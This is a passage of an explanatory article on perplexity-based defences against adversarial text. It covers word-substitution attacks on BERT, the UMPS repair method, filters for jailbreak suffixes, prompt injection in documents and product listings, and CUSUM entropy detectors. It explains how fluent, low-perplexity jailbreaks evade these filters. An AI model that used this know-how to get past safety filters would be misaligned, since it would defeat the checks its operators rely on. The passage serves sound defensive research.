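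Actual measurements are somewhat less favourable. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) tested a perplexity detector on attacks against BERT on IMDB. The AUC was 0.77 for TextFooler, 0.72 for PWWS, 0.68 for BAE and 0.67 for TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. The PWWS figure is a little below the table's estimate of 0.78. Perplexity was the weakest of the five methods compared for all four attacks. FGWS, which uses word frequency, scored between 0.69 and 0.89, and the study's own method, which models the classifier's internal representations of ordinary texts, scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

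### Thresholds and base rates

A threshold that suits one kind of text can fail on another. By the estimates above, the IMDB threshold of 168 would flag about 45% of ordinary SST-2 sentences, and the SST-2 threshold of 1,130 would catch almost none of the adversarial IMDB reviews. To set the threshold, an operator therefore needs a sample of ordinary text that resembles the incoming text in length and subject.

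Adversarial texts are also rare in most settings, so even a modest false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming reviews are adversarial and that the detector catches 37% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 37 adversarial reviews and 495 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in 14 is correct. Raising the threshold until it flags 1% of ordinary reviews leaves about 18 correct flags and 99 false ones. On a test set in which half the texts are adversarial, as in many experiments, 88% of the same detector's flags would be correct at the 5% false-positive rate.

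### Repairing the text with UMPS

Ge and colleagues used perplexity to repair texts instead of flagging them. Their defence, UMPS (short for "Uncovering the Mask and Perplexity-guided Sampling"), edits every text before it reaches the classifier, whether or not anyone has attacked it. It first tries to undo misspellings:

1. Split the text into words and look each one up in the GloVe vocabulary. Replace any word that is missing from it with a mask, a marker for a gap.
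2. Have RoBERTa, which Ge and colleagues trained further on film reviews with 20% of the words masked, propose eight words for each gap.
3. Insert the proposal whose spelling is closest to the word that was there.

For the last step, UMPS uses Jaro–Winkler similarity, which compares shared letters and their order and gives extra weight to a shared beginning. Identical words score 1. In one example, the text contained "flim" and the proposals included "video", "film" and "movie". "Film" has a similarity of about 0.93 to "flim", while the other two have about 0.48. RoBERTa proposes words that fit the context, and the spelling comparison favours the one the writer probably meant. The repair can't succeed if the right word is not among RoBERTa's eight proposals.

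The remaining steps deal with word substitutions:

4. Measure how strongly each word influences the classifier, using integrated gradients. This method moves each word's embedding from all zeros to its real value in 100 steps and averages the classifier's gradients along the way.
5. Select the most influential tenth of the words, and at least one.
6. For each selected word, collect its WordNet synonyms, try each in the sentence, and keep the one that gives the text the lowest GPT-2 perplexity.

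In the "flim" example, the most influential words were "heed" and "creative". UMPS replaced "creative" with "innovative" and "heed" with "mind", which it chose from a list that included "regard" and "attention".

The last step avoids the main weakness of a threshold detector. UMPS compares versions of one text that differ in a single word, so the predictability of the rest of the text doesn't matter. This step requires neither a threshold nor a judgement about whether the text is adversarial.

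### How well the repair works

The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. The two defences aimed at spelling are ScRNN, a word-recognition model, and BERT-Defense, which searches for the most sensible way to restore a damaged sentence.

| Dataset | Defence | Unattacked | Genetic | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 90.1 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| SST-2 | ScRNN | 88.4 | 41.9 | 76.8 | 47.6 |
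| SST-2 | BERT-Defense | 87.3 | 52.5 | 81.8 | 57.5 |
| SST-2 | FGWS | 86.2 | 74.0 | 39.1 | 75.4 |
| SST-2 | UMPS | 89.6 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| IMDB | None | 93.6 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 54.3 |
| IMDB | ScRNN | 93.2 | 50.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 |
| IMDB | BERT-Defense | 91.1 | 63.0 | 87.3 | 76.0 |
| IMDB | FGWS | 92.4 | 77.0 | 54.0 | 70.0 |
| IMDB | UMPS | 91.9 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 79.6 |

UMPS had the highest accuracy under attack in 17 of the 18 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. FGWS did better in the remaining one, the PWWS attack on the BiLSTM with IMDB. UMPS is the only one of the four methods that handles misspellings and substitutions about equally well. When Ge and colleagues ran its two halves separately, the spelling half did better against TextBugger, and the synonym half did better against the genetic attack and PWWS.

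UMPS slightly lowers accuracy on unattacked text. BERT lost 0.5 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on IMDB, and the two older networks lost between 1.9 and 3.3. UMPS also rewrites ordinary texts, for instance changing "process" to "operation", and some of those changes evidently alter the label.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from perplexity. UMPS replaces only a tenth of the words, or one word in an 18-word sentence, although Ge and colleagues say attacks usually modify around 20%. The repair can succeed without restoring the original because these three attacks stop as soon as the label changes. Many of their texts are therefore only just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, and almost any further edit to an influential word might push them back. Choosing a random synonym in the last step, instead of the one with the lowest perplexity, would show how much the ranking adds,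 but Ge and colleagues did not run this control. FGWS, which inserts the most frequent replacement, reached 74.0% against the genetic attack on SST-2, compared with 80.3% for UMPS. This suggests that ranking by perplexity may help, but the two methods also choose the words to replace differently.

Ge and colleagues do not report any attack aimed at UMPS itself, which is a serious gap. The genetic attack and PWWS need only the output probabilities, so an attacker could run either one against the classifier and its repair step together and stop only when the repaired text is misclassified. The accuracies in the table hold for attackers who don't know about the defence.

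UMPS also needs the classifier's gradients in step 4, so people who use a commercial classifier over the internet can't use it. The part of UMPS that looks up synonyms may work particularly well against PWWS, because PWWS also takes its substitutes from WordNet, and looking up a substitute's synonyms often returns the original word. Ge and colleagues did not include the particle-swarm attack in these experiments. That attack takes its substitutes from HowNet, and they are often not synonyms.

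### Filters for prompts to large language models

From 2023 on, much of the work on perplexity detection moved from classifiers to chatbots. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. One early automated jailbreak adds about 20 tokens to a request. An optimisation program chooses them for their effect on the model, and the added text is usually gibberish.

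In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters against this attack. One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and uses the highest perplexity of any window. Using windows keeps ordinary text from diluting the perplexity of the gibberish. For example, if a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens averaging 3.5 nats and 20 gibberish tokens averaging 9, its overall perplexity is 57, not far above the 33 of the ordinary part. A window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 8,100.

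Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without any added string. Across five chatbots, at most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the whole-text filter, and none passed the windowed one. The added strings were so odd that detecting them hardly required the original text for comparison.

The filters also wrongly flagged some normal instructions, an average of 6.3% for the whole-text filter and 8.9% for the windowed filter. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the chatbot. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless requests and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of refusing them.

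Unlike Ge and colleagues, they also tested an attack that tried to evade the filter by keeping the perplexity of its prompts low. It could get past the whole-text filter almost every time, but only about 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, and by then the attack worked about as well as the harmful request on its own. They attributed this to the weak optimisation programs of the time and left open whether better ones would change the result.

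Alon and Kamfonas proposed a similar filter, also in 2023. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of the optimised strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Because a threshold alone produced too many false alarms, they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. The film-review data show why length is useful. By the estimate above, about 6% of ordinary SST-2 sentences also have a perplexity over 1,000, but hardly any of the longer IMDB reviews do.

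### Fluent attacks

These filters depend on the attack being hard to read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material a chatbot processes, such as a document or an email. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. The study also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false alarms.

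In 2026, Pratap and colleagues audited six defences using publicly circulating jailbreak prompts that read as ordinary, if strange, requests. They ran 100 prompts on six open-weight models and scored each with a perplexity filter at five thresholds, giving 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although the jailbreak had succeeded in 346 (11.5%). A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 other records.

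The 3,000 records all come from the same 100 prompts, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If those prompts were a random sample, zero detections would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, the conclusion that such prompts get past a perplexity filter would hold. The audit also claims that no threshold could work because the jailbreaks are at least as predictable as ordinary prompts. This is harder to assess because the audit did not measure false alarms on ordinary prompts.

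*Beyond Explicit Refusals* gives a direct measure of overlap. Its comparison of adversarial documents with ordinary passages, described earlier, covered three sets of questions.

| Dataset | Type of question | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | General factual | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | General, needing several facts | 0.760 |
| FiQA | Financial | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, the detector performs close to chance. On FiQA, the adversarial documents usually have lower perplexity than the originals, so reversing the detector to flag low-perplexity documents would give an AUC of 0.80. The same reversed rule would give an AUC of 0.24 on HotpotQA. A defender would have to know in advance whether adversarial documents in a given collection tend to have higher or lower perplexity.

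On HotpotQA, the adversarial documents had a slightly lower mean perplexity than the ordinary passages (13.1 versus 13.3, as reported earlier), but the AUC of 0.76 means that a random adversarial document has higher perplexity than a random ordinary passage about three times out of four. This can happen if a minority of ordinary passages have very high perplexity. Those passages would raise the mean but barely affect the AUC, which depends only on rank order.

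### Perplexity, length and a change of domain

Sellers can also attack shopping assistants built on language models by writing persuasive product descriptions that make the model rank their products higher. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a windowed GPT-2 filter on 1,152 manipulated texts, most of them product listings and the rest web passages. The filter caught 2.8% of one type of attack and 5.4% of the other, while wrongly flagging 1.3% of honest texts. Its AUC was 0.66.

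Even that AUC probably overstates how odd the manipulated texts are. The attacker adds text to an existing listing, so the original windows remain and the highest perplexity over all windows can hardly fall. It will often rise just because there are more windows. A detector that flagged any text over 3,437 characters, regardless of wording, had an AUC of 0.99, since the manipulated texts were typically more than three times as long as the honest ones. Its AUC dropped to chance when Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to a normal length.

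In the same study, a threshold transferred badly to text from a new source. The defence that Yu and colleagues propose includes a perplexity check, which flags a text if any ten-token window has a perplexity above 20,000, a value they chose using their own listings and web passages. When they applied it to 1,776 attack strings from another team, many of them unnatural, it caught only 22% and flagged 0.23% of honest descriptions from the same source. Yet the AUC on that collection was 0.92. A threshold of about 8,757 would have given a false-positive rate of 1% there and caught between 23% and 63% of the strings, depending on the model that produced them, but setting it requires honest texts from the new source.

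### Following changes along the text

A window's fixed length may not match the length of the adversarial part. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) instead keeps a running total as the chatbot processes a prompt, based on the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token arrives, whereas surprisal measures how unlikely the actual token was.

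The detector first calculates the median entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every conversation, and a measure of spread around it. It then converts the entropy at each position t of the user's text to a standardised value Z_t, the distance from the median in units of that spread. The running total is

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t),

starting from W_0 = 0. The detector raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. If the values of Z are 0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the total goes 0.5, 0, 0.8, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.0. The second value resets the total to zero, and the later run of moderately high values builds up until it crosses a threshold of, say, 3.5. None of those values is remarkable alone. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and it dates from 1954.

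Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 prompts with adversarial endings. The endings came from five attack methods, several of them designed to produce fluent text. The table shows the AUC for six chatbots. The windowed column uses the best of five window lengths for each model.

| Model | Whole-text perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
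| Llama 2, 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The first column is at chance because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the harmless prompts to match the perplexities of three of the five attacks. That column therefore doesn't measure how often whole-text perplexity would fail on ordinary traffic. The comparison between the other two columns is fairer, and the running total does better on four models, the same on one and worse on one.

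The improvement comes more from accumulating the signal than from using entropy. On the smaller Llama 2, a running total of surprisals had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy and 0.78 for the single highest surprisal in the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. The running total also locates the attack better. On the same model, 80% of its alarms fell inside the adversarial ending of a prompt, and the rest fell on harmless prompts. For the windowed filters, between 17% and 46% of alarms fell entirely inside the ending.

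The running total's advantage shrinks when the attack is new. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold on some attack methods and tested it on one they had left out. They measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The running total averaged between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the best windowed filter at 0.47 to 0.51. The scores are low partly because these tests included fewer attacks, but they suggest that the running total is no better than windows at catching a new kind of attack. Some of the five attack methods try to keep perplexity low, but none is designed to evade the running total.

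When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For a more realistic test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks, in line with the 3% to 10% of unsafe or toxic inputs that they cite for real chat logs. If Jain and colleagues' whole-text filter caught all 724 attacks and kept its 6.3% false-positive rate, it would also raise about 1,040 false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

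Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore used their detector as Jain and colleagues had suggested, to choose which prompts to check further. They sent only prompts with a high running total to LLaMA Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and takes about half a second per prompt. This reduced the number of prompts LLaMA Guard processed by 42% without lowering its F1 of about 0.8. A windowed perplexity filter used the same way reduced the number by 18%.
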